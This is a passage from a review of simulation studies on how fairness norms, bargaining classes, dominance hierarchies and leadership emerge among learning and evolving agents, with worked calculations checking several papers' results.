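Spatial structure can also help fair splits evolve, because individuals that interact only with neighbours face the consequences of their own strategies more often. Krakovská and Hanel cite work in which players on a ring made relatively fair offers, but offers became much greedier as random long-distance links replaced local ones.

### A fairness weight for learning agents

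In most of these models, individuals copy successful neighbours. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in September 2026 to study how an explicit fairness weight changes bargaining.

Two Q-learners play the ultimatum game repeatedly, one always as proposer and the other always as responder. The proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the sum, and the responder can set any of these as its minimum. Both see both actions from the previous round. Each agent keeps one table of expected payoffs and another of expected fairness rewards. The fairness reward is a fixed amount, r, that both receive whenever their payoffs are equal. To choose an action, an agent multiplies the payoff table by 1 − ω and the fairness table by ω, the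 fairness weight, and adds the results.

Zhang and colleagues set the weight ω by hand and kept it fixed, without using a search to copy or select it. The "evolution" in their title refers to changes in the agents' behaviour as they learn.

Even when ω was 0, both agents chose the fair action about 85% of the time, so repeated play between two selfish learners already produced most of the fairness. Zhang and colleagues then tested weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with r at 0.2. The table combines what the agents learned with a simple calculation of their weighted rewards from a single round.

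| Fairness weight | Proposer: fair offer | Proposer: accepted low offer | Responder: accepts low offer | Responder: refuses low offer | Learned offer | Learned minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.04 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 | More often 0.3 than 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.5 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 |

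At a weight of 0.2, the responder earned less than the proposer on average. At 0.5 and 0.8, the two earned the same. Surprisingly, the responder's minimum fell at 0.5 and rose again at 0.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reversal to competition between the two objectives, and describe the responder at 0.5 as forgiving.

The single-round rewards suggest how the reversal works. At 0.2, the proposer has an incentive to make a low offer, especially after a round in which the responder's minimum was low, so a responder that refuses low offers keeps its future offers from falling. At 0.5, the proposer offers half anyway. The responder then loses almost none of its reward by setting a low minimum, and the low minimum lets the deal go through when the proposer, which picks a random action 1% of the time, offers 0.3. At 0.8, the responder gets more weighted reward from refusing a low offer than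 from accepting it.

Refusing an offer earns a fairness reward because both players then get zero, which counts as equal. At a weight of 1, responders chose all three minimums about equally often, including the one that rejects an even split. The reward is the same whether the players share the sum equally or lose it, a limitation it shares with the equality score of a stripped Harvest field.

In another version, the proposer had no fairness weight and saw only its own previous offer. When the responder's weight was also low, both agents settled on the low split almost every time. Raising the responder's weight alone restored even splits. With both weights at 0, the two versions differ only in what the proposer sees, but offers were almost never fair in this version and mostly fair in the other, so information can matter as much as the reward weight.

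### Fair AI agents among human bargainers

The responder's power to refuse is also central to *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, with AI agents added to either side. Proposers offer 50% or 10%, and responders either accept any offer or insist on 50%. The simulated humans tend to copy better-paid members of their own side, while the AI agents always offer or demand half.

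Fair AI receivers were better than fair AI proposers at making humans fair. When humans paid little attention to differences in payoff, a single AI receiver made both human proposers and human receivers fully fair, while a single AI proposer made the human proposers fair but only some of the human receivers. When humans almost always copied whoever earned more, about 58 AI receivers produced full fairness, while AI proposers alone had no effect on either group.

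A fair proposer offers half to everyone, so a human receiver gains nothing by insisting on half. Receivers that reject low offers reduce what a greedy proposer earns. If M AI receivers of this kind join 100 humans who accept anything, a proposer who makes a low offer earns 0.9 × 100/(100 + M) on average, compared with 0.5 for a fair offer.

By this calculation, however, low offers stop being the better strategy only when M exceeds 80. With 58 AI receivers, a low offer still earns 0.57, so fairness can spread only by chance. Song and colleagues' formula gives one fair proposer a chance of about 10^−299 of converting the rest. With 57 AI receivers, the chance is about 10^−315, which ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent at full precision. The sharp threshold at 58 may therefore be partly due to rounding. The advantage of AI receivers under weaker selection does not depend on that threshold.

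Song and colleagues also tested "discriminatory" AI proposers, which offer half to receivers who insist on it and 10% to everyone else. Under the strongest selection, about eight of them were enough to make both groups fair. These proposers spread a fair norm by offering less to people who would accept less. To do this, they need to know each receiver's minimum in advance, and the model assumes they know it perfectly. Their success also depended more on the size of the offers. The fully fair state prevailed in about half of the settings tested, compared with 88% for the unconditional AI agents, although those tests allowed up to 100 AI agents on each side.

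Strategies evolve in the model, which has no reward weights. Its humans never change roles, meet everyone equally often, and copy an AI agent as readily as a person. The last assumption may be optimistic, since Song and colleagues note that people often cooperate less with machines.

### Meaningless tags and lasting classes

The same kind of bargaining can settle into unequal classes. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) let agents demand 30, 50 or 70% of a sum. Each agent remembers the demands of its recent opponents and usually makes the demand that would earn the most against them, but sometimes it picks one at random.

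Suppose an agent remembers 20 opponents, of whom 12 demanded 70 and eight demanded 50. Demanding 50 would succeed 40% of the time and earn 20 on average, while demanding 30 always earns 30, so the agent demands 30. An agent that remembers 15 demands for 30 and five for 50 expects to earn 52.5 by demanding 70, compared with 50 from an even split, so it demands 70. Opponents remember these demands, which makes them more likely to respond to low demands with 70 and to high demands with 30.

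Agents without visible differences cannot tell which opponents will give in. Populations either settled on even splits or stayed in a "fractious" state, where agents alternated between high and low demands and earned only about a quarter of the sum on average. Axtell and colleagues then gave half of the 100 agents a dark tag and the other half a light one. The tags had no effect on ability, but agents kept a separate memory for each tag.

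In one run, after 225 periods, agents divided evenly with their own type, while dark agents took 70 from light ones. In another, dark agents also divided evenly among themselves, but light agents fought each other and gave in to dark ones. No agent in either run cared about another's reward. The ranking came entirely from agents' expectations, so a weight matrix for this society would show only self-interest.

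Such a class system barely lowers the equality score. If agents meet both types equally often in the first run, dark agents average 60 and light agents 40, which gives a score of 0.9. A researcher looking for hierarchy would have to compare rewards by tag.

In theory, equal splits prevail in the very long run if memories are long enough and random demands are rare. But even a group of just ten agents, with no tags, a memory length of 13 and a 10% rate of random choice, took more than 100,000 periods on average to leave the fractious state. Escapes from class systems were so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not measure them. If an evolutionary search stops after a reasonable time, researchers could easily mistake such a state for the final outcome.

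Weisbuch (2017), in *Persistence of discrimination*, disputes that classes emerge from equality in this way. His agents score each demand by the rewards it has earned them, giving older rewards less weight, and they experiment less as their preferences grow stronger. Two tagged groups could reach a stable state in which one demanded 70 and the other 30, but only if one group leaned towards high demands from the start. He concludes that learning can deepen and preserve discrimination that began for other reasons, such as war or invasion.

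Noise may explain the disagreement, since agents in the original model made random demands at a constant rate, which could push one group into an early lead. Location also matters. In *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices*, Poza, Santos and colleagues moved the game to a grid where agents meet only their neighbours, and Weisbuch reports that different norms sometimes took hold in different parts of it.

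### Wealth and social position

Inequality can appear without tags when agents always bargain with the same neighbours. In *The emergence of social inequality*, Oliveira (2023) placed 120 Q-learners with equal starting wealth in a circle. Each agent made the same demand of both neighbours. Each pair divided their combined wealth, which later depended on how well they had bargained. The agents wasted only about 2% of the resources, yet most ended with between 0.4 and 1.5 times their starting wealth. Neighbours who demand 70% and 30% waste nothing, so moving towards an even split would not make them more efficient.

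Oliveira also built societies with between one and 12 classes, in which richer agents bargained mostly with other rich agents. With four classes, final wealth no longer depended on an agent's starting class, but with six or 12, agents that started richer stayed richer. Bargaining across a small gap can equalise wealth, because if one agent brings 1 and the other brings 2, an even split of the total leaves both with 1.5. But in a hierarchy with many classes, the poorest agents rarely bargain with anyone much richer.

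Social mobility did not reduce inequality between classes in the 12-class society. When the program moved agents to new positions according to their wealth, the average wealth of each class stayed about the same and the differences within classes shrank. Of the agents that started at the bottom, 77% finished in the lowest rank. These simulations show how classes persist, but not how they first arise, because Oliveira built the classes into the model.

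In Krakovská and Hanel's model, agents play the ultimatum game for energy, and the agent with the higher status is more likely to propose. Agents age, have children, and die if they run out of energy. Each inherits an offer, the minimum it will accept, and weights that determine how much traits such as age or energy count towards status. The model is unusual because these weights evolve and create ranks, but they apply to traits, not to another agent's reward. Agents do not learn during their lives.

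When everyone could meet everyone and status could depend on six traits, one trait, whether an agent offered more than it demanded, received 76–90% of the weight. Nearly every agent did this, so the trait barely separated agents by status. Roles were close to random, and offers were only 3–9%. Populations that ranked agents by age alone died out, apparently because they never evolved offers generous enough to keep low-status agents alive.

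In local networks, where children formed links only with their parents and their parents' neighbours, the population split into isolated clans. If status depended on energy and agents could not reproduce before the age of 15, offers rose to about 90%. The richer agent in these clans always proposed, and gave most of the food to its poorer partner. Energy was more equal than in any other setting, even though the roles were strictly ranked.

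Krakovská and Hanel suggest that generosity spread because agents need healthy neighbours to eat and reproduce. Relatedness probably helped, since the clans consisted largely of families. Children were also more likely to copy the traits of their higher-status parent, so the model does not isolate the effect of deciding who proposes.

### Equal splits and egalitarian preferences

A population can evolve to divide things equally without its members valuing equality. In 1996 simulations of the demand game, the philosopher Brian Skyrms found that populations reached even splits from more starting points than they reached any unequal division. But his individuals inherited a demand rather than a preference. The tagged agents divided evenly with their own type and took 70% from the other type, so their even splits did not indicate an egalitarian attitude either.

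In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell asks whether selection can favour a fair-minded attitude itself. Pairs of agents play 50 rounds of a game in which each demands 25, 50 or 75% of a sum. Selfish agents value only their own share, while fair-minded agents subtract from that value a quarter of the gap between the two shares, whichever player is ahead. Players don't know each other's type, but learn what to expect from their partner's past demands. Selection then acts only on the material rewards, shown here for a sum of 10 per round.

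| Pair | Rounds 1–50: each player's average total | Runs ending in even splits |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 228 each | 82% |
| Selfish and fair-minded | 223 for the selfish agent, 236 for the fair-minded one | 90% |
| Two fair-minded agents | 234 each | 95% |

A fair-minded agent earns more than a selfish one against either type of partner, so its preference spreads from any starting share in a very large population. With 200 agents, the preference took over the population in 990 of 1,000 simulations. The advantage comes from repeated play, as it does for the egalitarian learners that McAvoy and colleagues studied.

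Fair-minded agents have an advantage partly because they are slower to give in. A selfish agent that expects its partner to demand either 50% or 75% gives in once it thinks 75% is more likely. A fair-minded agent holds out until it puts the probability of the 75% demand above 71%, because it dislikes getting less than its partner. Pairs of fair-minded agents therefore waste fewer rounds on incompatible demands. In mixed pairs, the fair-minded agent also ends up with the larger share more often, in about 7% of runs compared with 2% for its selfish partner.

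Torsell claims only that egalitarian preferences can spread, not that they usually will. The model includes only two types and one game, and the same preference might be a disadvantage in other games. The advantage nearly disappeared when the unequal shares were 40% and 60%. Some economists also doubt that inequity aversion explains much of what people do in bargaining experiments, though Torsell argues that its evolution would still be interesting.

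A more specific doubt is that the model ties a dislike of being behind to a dislike of being ahead. An agent that hated being behind but enjoyed being ahead would hold out just as long against a demanding partner, and would be quicker to take 75% from a weak one. It might also clash more often with others like itself, so it might not succeed. But until someone adds this type to the population, the result could reflect selection for envy as much as for a preference for equality.

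## How hierarchies form among agents

Agents that recognise one another individually can rank themselves without the visible tags that the classes in the bargaining game needed. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of selfish learners to compete in pairs, and every group settled into a stable ranking. Like the bargaining classes, these rankings did not depend on authoritarian weights.

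### Selfish agents that play Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two players each choose hawk or dove. In Rachum and colleagues' version, a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 points and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 points each. Each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, so the game has two stable outcomes, each favouring a different player.

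Rachum and colleagues trained agents in populations of six. For every episode, the program divided the six agents into new random pairs, and each pair played one round. Each agent saw only a number that identified its opponent. It had its own neural network, trained only with the other five agents, and learned only from its raw reward. The researchers did not evolve reward weights or impose ranks.

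One agent counts as dominating another if it plays hawk against the other much more often than the other plays hawk against it, with a difference of more than 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this standard, all 300 populations reached a dominance hierarchy. They produced 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three populations.

Each agent's rank seems to have been random. Of the 248 hierarchies, 231 were strict orders from first to last. Six agents can form 720 such orders, and about 280 random draws would yield about 232 different ones.

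The other 17 contained cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. If a coin toss decided each of the 15 pairs among six agents independently, only about 2% of populations would end up in a strict order, and the rest would contain cycles. What happens in one pair must therefore affect the others. One likely reason is that an agent uses the same network against every opponent, so success as a hawk against one makes it more likely to play hawk against the rest.

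Agents also need to recognise their opponents to form a hierarchy. Rachum and colleagues varied how often the opponent's identifying number was replaced with a random one, from no episodes to all of them. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the more the agents differed in aggression. One-way reward weights depend on agents being recognisable for a similar reason.

### What the ranking saves

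If the six agents could not tell each other apart and all played hawk equally often, the stable rate of playing hawk would be 5 in 13, or 38%. Two hawks would then meet in 15% of rounds, and each agent would lose an average of 0.77 points per round. A strict ranking avoids these fights and raises the average to 1.5, but how much each agent gains depends on its rank.

| Opponents the agent dominates | Average points per round |
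|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2 |

Five of the six agents do better than they would without a ranking, and the one at the bottom does worse. The bottom agent still has no reason to challenge the others, because it loses 10 points by playing hawk against a dominant opponent and 2 by giving way. The other five enforce the ranking in this way while pursuing their own rewards.

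The payoffs also make ranking look especially useful, because a hawk and a dove earn 3 points between them while two doves earn nothing. If two doves earned 2.5 points each, the game would still be Chicken and ranking would still prevent fights, but a dominant and a subordinate agent would earn less together than two peaceful agents.

A hierarchy can persist after most of its members are replaced. Rachum and colleagues put as many as four trained agents in a new group and filled the remaining places with untrained ones. With only two trained agents, about 80% of the relationships among the newcomers typically matched those among the agents they replaced, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The trained agents attacked newcomers who had replaced agents they used to dominate, and gave way to those who had replaced agents above them. The newcomers probably applied what they learned from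 this when they met each other.

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with hens and mice. In both 20 groups of 12 male mice and 30 groups of 12 agents, the top and bottom ranks were the most likely to be held by a single individual, while cycles were more common in the middle. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice, and cycles placed at random would also fall mostly in the middle. A three-way cycle can cover a middle rank in three ways, but the top rank in only one.

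At higher learning rates, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another, so the stability of ranks depends partly on how fast agents learn. Rachum and colleagues report similar results from SocDom, a 2021 model by the biologist Olof Leimar. SocDom combines reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm and is closer to real animal behaviour.

### Winning, losing and fiercer aggression

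In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to win the next, and one that has just lost is more likely to lose again. These winner and loser effects can turn identical individuals into a ranked group.

Suppose two agents fight repeatedly, and each agent's chance of winning is its share of their combined dominance values. After each fight, the winner's value rises and the loser's falls by a step size multiplied by the chance the loser had of winning. Both values start at 10. With a step size of 1, the first fight changes them to 10.5 and 9.5, so the winner's chance of winning the next fight is 52.5%. With a step size of 10, the values become 15 and 5, and the winner's chance rises to 75%. A second win raises it to 87.5%.

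Hemelrijk (2002), in *Self-Organization and Natural Selection in the Evolution of Complex Despotic Societies*, uses a rule of this kind in a simulation called DomWorld. Its agents stay near their group and sometimes fight those that come too close. All start with the same dominance value, and an unexpected win changes the values more than an expected one. When Hemelrijk made aggression more intense, an egalitarian group became despotic, meaning that its hierarchy became steeper, with larger differences between agents in their success at fighting.

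The agents' positions reinforced the effect. Low-ranking agents fled from everyone and ended up at the edge of the group, which left dominant agents in the centre even though they had no preference for it. Agents then had neighbours of similar rank, so when a lower-ranking agent won a fight, the two agents' values changed only a little. When Hemelrijk made agents return to the group more slowly, the group spread out, this pattern disappeared, and the hierarchy became less steep even with the same number of fights.

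DomWorld's agents follow fixed rules and do not evolve, so Hemelrijk needs a separate argument for why aggression would become fiercer. She proposes that selection favours fiercer individuals when food is scarce and clumped. She also cites another team's simulation, in which spider colonies survived food shortages longer if dominant members took most of the food. A few spiders then ate enough to breed, as in the earlier food-division example, where breeding required 5 units. A steep hierarchy may therefore save a group from extinction even though most of its members go hungry.

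### How much a dominant can take

In *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983), Vehrencamp calls a society despotic or egalitarian depending on how evenly its members reproduce. In the model, dominants take as large a share of reproduction as they can without making it better for subordinates to leave. *Problems of distinguishing among models of reproductive skew* describes the subordinate's remaining share as a bribe to stay and cooperate.

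Suppose two unrelated birds raise four chicks together. Alone, the dominant would raise two and the subordinate one. The subordinate stays as long as one of the four chicks is its own, so the dominant can have three. If half of all birds that leave die before breeding, the subordinate can expect only half a chick elsewhere, and the dominant can take 3.5 on average. If the subordinate could raise two chicks alone, the dominant could take only two. The society becomes more despotic when subordinates can expect fewer offspring from leaving or when living together becomes much more productive.

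Kinship makes the split more unequal. If the two birds are full siblings, the subordinate values each of its sibling's chicks half as much as one of its own. Leaving is worth 2 to it (one chick of its own plus half of its sibling's two). Staying without breeding is also worth 2 (half of its sibling's four), so the dominant can keep all the breeding to itself, even though the siblings care equally about each other.

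### Leaders who raise output

Vehrencamp assumes that a dominant individual already exists. In *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, Powers and Lehmann (2014) ask how one could arise in an egalitarian society whose members are free to refuse.

The simulated people live on 50 patches of land and inherit a preference for having a leader or doing without. On each patch, the program picks the leader at random from those who want one. People may produce a surplus together, for example by building an irrigation system. The leader keeps a share of the surplus, the size of which is also an inherited trait, and uses that share to have more children. The rest allows the patch to support more followers. A follower's children move away if the leader kept more than they tolerate, but some die on the way.

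The chance of producing a surplus is e^(−gn), where n is the number of people and g measures how much coordination worsens as the group grows. With a leader, g is 0.01, which the table compares with two values for leaderless groups.

| People | With a leader | Leaderless, g = 0.1 | Leaderless, g = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 14% | 67% |
| 40 | 67% | 2% | 45% |
| 80 | 45% | 0.03% | 20% |

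When leaderless groups had a g of 0.1, the preference for leaders spread, and the average population of a patch rose from about 40 to about 80 if people could move safely. With a g of 0.02, leaders made too little difference for the preference to spread.

Leaders became more despotic when leaving was more dangerous. When moving was safe, they evolved to share most of the surplus, since greedy leaders lost followers. When one in five movers died, followers evolved to tolerate greedier leaders, who kept much more of the surplus. Powers and Lehmann point to early states in Peru's narrow valleys and along the Nile, where mountains or desert made it hard to leave, and contrast them with the open Amazon basin.

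Population growth then made the change hard to reverse. When the surplus supported many extra people, followers became numerous enough to crowd leaderless people off the land, but when it supported only a few, leaderless people soon returned.

Agents in this model don't learn during their lifetimes or give weight to one another's rewards. A lottery decides who leads, so leaders and followers can have identical traits, and the inequality between them comes from their positions.

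Powers and Lehmann assume that leaders improve coordination. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, instead derive this advantage from a model of how long a group takes to agree. One person at a time speaks to 30 others, and each listener moves some fraction of the way towards the speaker's opinion. That fraction equals the difference in their influence, with a minimum of 1%. A leader with an influence of 0.75 therefore moves a follower with 0.25 halfway, while one follower moves another by only 1%. The leader is also 81 times as likely to speak as any one follower. Groups with one leader agreed sooner than leaderless groups, and their time to agree increased less with group size, although the leader knew no more than anyone else.

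Much of this advantage follows from the assumption that equals hardly persuade each other. If they moved each other by 10% instead, leaderless groups would agree much faster and have less to gain from a leader.

Perret and colleagues then let influence evolve. Time spent reaching agreement reduced the surplus, and people whose original opinion was closer to the final decision received larger shares. The population evolved a few influential leaders and many followers, and groups grew from 50 people to several hundred. Within a group, selection favoured individuals with more influence, but groups with few leaders produced more and sent out more migrants, most of them followers.

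Hierarchy did not last when discussions reached many listeners at once or when delays did little harm. It also collapsed when influence brought too large a share. By default, the largest possible share was twice the smallest. As Perret and colleagues raised this ratio towards six, more people evolved high influence, until too few followers were left. This problem does not arise in Powers and Lehmann's model, because each patch has only one leader, however greedy.

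*Playing the political game* extends the argument to groups that negotiate their own rules for cooperation. As these groups grow, negotiation takes more effort, and hierarchy evolves to reduce that effort. Influence can also become unequal simply because people defer to those whom others already follow. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* measured this tendency in an experiment and found that it was strong enough in simulated groups for a few individuals to lead most decisions without coercion. The study uses this result to question whether prehistoric societies were egalitarian.

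### Coalitions against dominants

The usual view is that early human societies were egalitarian because subordinates joined forces. According to *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, bands of 20 to 30 mobile foragers typically discourage would-be dominants through ridicule, ostracism, exile and even execution. Apes form coalitions too, but *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* notes that the coalitions that reduce differences in rank are usually small and short-lived. Its model supports the idea that greater intelligence made larger coalitions possible by helping people attract allies and remember past conflicts.

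Tamura and Takikawa, in *Modelling the emergence of an egalitarian society in the n-player game framework*, simulate an owner who may try to keep a resource and a coalition that may punish the attempt. Egalitarian behaviour evolved more easily when groups were large, losses from fighting were small and individuals differed in strength.

Large groups favour equality in this model and hierarchy in the leadership models. The two results are compatible, because a larger group contains more potential opponents for a dominant but also more people who have to agree. If a dominant can beat any five ordinary members, it is safe in a group of six but vulnerable in a group of 20, provided that at least six others attack together. Each of them would rather stay out of the fight and share the food afterwards, so forming the coalition is itself a social dilemma. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian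 societies* found another reason why size can favour hierarchy, which is that larger groups in its hawk-dove game had a higher proportion of hawks and more conflict.

Members of a coalition must also know who sides with whom, which quickly becomes harder as the group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 30 people form 435. In *Phase transition from egalitarian to hierarchical societies*, Caticha, Calsaverini and Vicente (2018) model how each person remembers these relationships. With enough mental capacity per pair, people remember every relationship directly, and everyone has an equal place in the network. With too little, they remember only how each person relates to one central figure and infer the rest. Caticha and colleagues suggest that human societies became more equal as brains grew and more hierarchical again when farming increased the size of groups. The model describes perceptions,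 so it explains real ranks only if people come to tolerate the inequality they perceive.

In the stage between equality and a single long-term leader, the central figure keeps changing. In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) find that a new individual can replace a leader, who then goes from rich to poor. They connect the shift towards a single long-term leader with food stores and weapons that let one person control large quantities of resources.

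### Sharing under unequal access to food

In *Inequality and the Emergence of Social Stratification*, Gower-Winter and Nitschke (2023) let beliefs about sharing evolve while some households had land and others had none. There were 100 patches of land, each yielding up to 1 unit of food per step, and each household needed 0.5 units. With 100 households, each could have its own patch. With 200, half had no land, but full sharing could still feed everyone in good conditions. With 300, there was too little food for everyone even with full sharing.

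A household's status is the food it holds plus all the food it has ever given away. Each household compares its status with another's to determine whether the other is its superior, peer or subordinate. Two evolving numbers set the probabilities that it helps a hungry peer and a hungry subordinate. Fitness is status, so households can succeed by giving food away or by hoarding it. Every 15 steps, some households adopt beliefs from others or change their own at random.

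Gower-Winter and Nitschke measure stratification as the first probability minus the second, in percentage points. The table shows the range across ten patterns of food shortage, with 50 runs per pattern.

| Starting beliefs | 100 households | 200 households |
|---|---|---|
| All share | Up to 1.4 | 2.4 to 9.3 |
| Half share, half refuse | Up to 1.4 | 0.7 to 6.3 |
| All refuse | Up to 6.0 | 7.8 to 27.2 |

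Unequal access to land made households more willing to help peers than subordinates, especially in populations that started out selfish. With 300 households, this gap narrowed in those populations because households had become less willing to help peers, not more willing to help subordinates. A small gap can therefore mean either that a society is fair or that nobody in it helps anyone.

Mixed populations were the least stratified when half the households had no land, and Gower-Winter and Nitschke attribute this to their diversity. But these populations also started with an average willingness to share of 50%, while the uniform ones started at 0 or 100%. Testing a uniform population that started at 50% would separate the two explanations.

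The experiment comes close to evolving one-way care, since households can treat others differently according to rank. But it evolves rules of behaviour, and the households do not learn from reward. It also builds in some of the hierarchy, because a subordinate with spare food always gives it to a hungry superior that asks.

### A hierarchy of speakers and listeners

In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026), rank develops out of cooperation. Agents gather food in groups of three, and one agent in each group becomes the speaker. Agents with higher ability are more likely to speak. Offspring inherit an ability close to that of the stronger parent, and mutation sometimes raises or lowers it. No agent's position is permanent, but over many tasks some agents may speak far more often than they listen.

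Mao and Tino measure the result with trophic incoherence, which ecologists developed for food webs. It assigns each agent a level so that, as far as possible, every speaker is exactly one level away from its listeners, then averages the squared deviations from that one-level gap. Trophic incoherence is 0 when the agents form perfect layers and 1 when two agents speak to each other equally often.

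A strict pecking order of six agents who all meet equally often scores 0.22 on this measure rather than 0, because the first agent cannot be one level away from both the second and the sixth. For very large groups, the score approaches one third. The ordered network that Mao and Tino show scores 0.31, about as low as a strict order of many agents could get if everyone met everyone else.

Over 30,000 steps, with 20 runs per setting, the size of mutations affected the outcome much more than the agents' initial differences did. When mutations were typically 0.1 points or less, on abilities that started around 100, the score stayed above 0.9. At about 0.5 points, the outcome varied, and at 1 or 2 points, stable hierarchies formed in run after run. The choice of speaker depends on absolute differences in ability, so small mutations leave all agents about equally likely to speak, while larger ones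 keep making some agents clearly more likely to speak than others.

The hierarchy is one of influence and barely affects how much food each agent gets. Food shares within a team are almost proportional to ability, so an agent with an ability of 101 gets only about 1% more than one with an ability of 100. The agents could therefore be strongly ranked as speakers and still eat almost equally well, although Mao and Tino present their findings as an account of structured inequality.

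### When the whole group gains

*Energy, hierarchy and the origin of inequality* suggests that hierarchies appear because they are useful and become very unequal because of coercion. Asking what the lowest members would have without the hierarchy helps distinguish usefulness from coercion, and the answer can change as the society grows.

By Powers and Lehmann's numbers, a group of 80 with a leader has a 45% chance of producing a surplus. If the leader keeps 80% of it, followers receive on average about 9% of the full surplus per person. That is more than they would get in a leaderless group of 80, which would produce almost no surplus, but less than the 14% they would average in a leaderless group of 20. Followers would therefore do better in small leaderless groups, but population growth has taken the land they would need, so their decision to stay does not show that they gain from the arrangement.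 This estimate leaves out surplus carried over from earlier generations.

Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, show a hierarchy that mainly moves resources upward. In groups of eight, members decide each round whether to contribute to common work, and they share the proceeds equally. They then fight in pairs, and the higher-ranked member wins 90% of the time. The winner takes the loser's share and moves up one rank, while the loser moves down one.

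Each member also inherits a weight, η, on the act of contributing. This is an evolved reward weight on an event, and the group's ranks form by themselves, but members calculate their actions instead of learning them. Members are also motivated by their expected payoff, which counts for less at lower ranks because lower-ranked members are more likely to lose it in a fight. Groups that contribute more leave more descendants, and so do richer members within each group.

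When ranks could move apart without limit, the top half of the population contributed almost nothing and took what the bottom half produced. The average weight on contributing stayed low, and ranks stopped changing.

The published settings suggest why the lower half kept contributing. If an average group has four contributors, a member who contributes gives up 1 point and gets back only 0.25. A member seven ranks below the starting point contributes if its weight is above about 0.02, because the lost payoff hardly counts for it. A member seven ranks above the starting point needs a weight above 0.42. The same inherited weight can therefore make agents at the bottom contribute and let those at the top exploit them.

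When Lozano and colleagues limited how far apart ranks could move, members changed position more often. An upper and a lower class still formed, but the weight on contributing rose, and much of the population cooperated.

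## Learned reward shares and evolved written rules

Evolution changes reward weights between generations, but agents can also change them as they learn, by trading shares of their rewards or adjusting how much reward they pool. In societies of language-model agents, a search can instead rewrite the rules the agents read.

### Trading shares of reward

*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* borrows its method from the stock market. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each agent starts out owning all of its own reward, and trading then works as follows:

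1. At each step, an agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect. It also chooses whether to buy back its own shares, buy the other agent's shares, or do neither.
2. A trade happens only if both agents want the same kind. They swap blocks of equal size, so both always own the same fraction of their own reward.
3. Each agent learns from the fraction of its own reward that it still owns, plus the fraction of the other's reward that it has bought.

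Once each agent owns half of both rewards, cooperating with a cooperator brings −1 and defecting brings −1.5. Against a defector, cooperating brings −1.5 and defecting −2. Cooperation is better in both cases, and stays better as long as each agent keeps less than two-thirds of its own reward. If agents trade shares in blocks of 50%, one trade is enough to make cooperation better. With blocks of 10%, it takes four trades, and the first three don't change which action is better. The agents learned to cooperate with either block size, although with 50% blocks they first drifted towards mutual defection.

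Cooperation failed when the agents could decide at every step whether to pool their rewards. Both agents had to agree to pool, but either could end the pooling on its own. Agents can also refuse to trade reward shares, but an agent that has traded its shares away can get them back only if its partner agrees. This probably explains why trading worked better.

Cleanup uses a simpler method. Before each episode, each agent names a percentage of its own reward to keep, and the larger percentage applies to both. Either agent can therefore prevent sharing by naming 100%. One agent learned to clean and the other to pick apples, but their total reward reached only about 11 and may not have been stable.

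The paper reports total reward but no equality score. If one agent picks all the apples and each agent keeps 60% of its own reward, the cleaner receives 40% of the apples' value and the equality score would be 0.9. If each agent keeps 80%, the score would be 0.7. Both scores hold only if the shares count as income and not just as a learning signal.

### Sharing levels that agents learn

In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) gave each agent a second learner, called a controller, to manage reward sharing. Six agents played Cleanup in three teams of two. Each controller divided its agent's reward into a part to keep, a part for a team pool and a part for a pool shared by all six. It could change this division every 96 episodes, or about 3,500 times in a run, and it learned to raise its own agent's average reward after sharing.

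Each agent puts a fraction of its reward into a pool, then takes from the pool in proportion to that fraction. Suppose two teammates earn 8 and 4 points, and the first contributes half of its reward and the second a quarter. The pool holds 5 points, of which the first takes two-thirds and the second one-third. They end up with about 7.3 and 4.7 points.

The two agents share at different levels, but each puts a weight of one-sixth on the other's reward. This formula always gives two agents equal weights on each other, as genetic similarity does. The controllers could therefore make some agents more involved in sharing than others, but they could not find hierarchical weights, even if such weights would have produced more apples.

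The agents began by sharing everything. With controllers, they earned 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing everything. Agents that always shared only within their teams earned slightly more than those with controllers, but their earnings were less equal. Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents under the sharing levels that the controllers had found. These agents earned the most of any group, and their earnings were much more equal than those of the fixed teams. Because the controllers started from full sharing, it is unclear whether selfish agents would learn to share this way.

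### Teams smaller than the population

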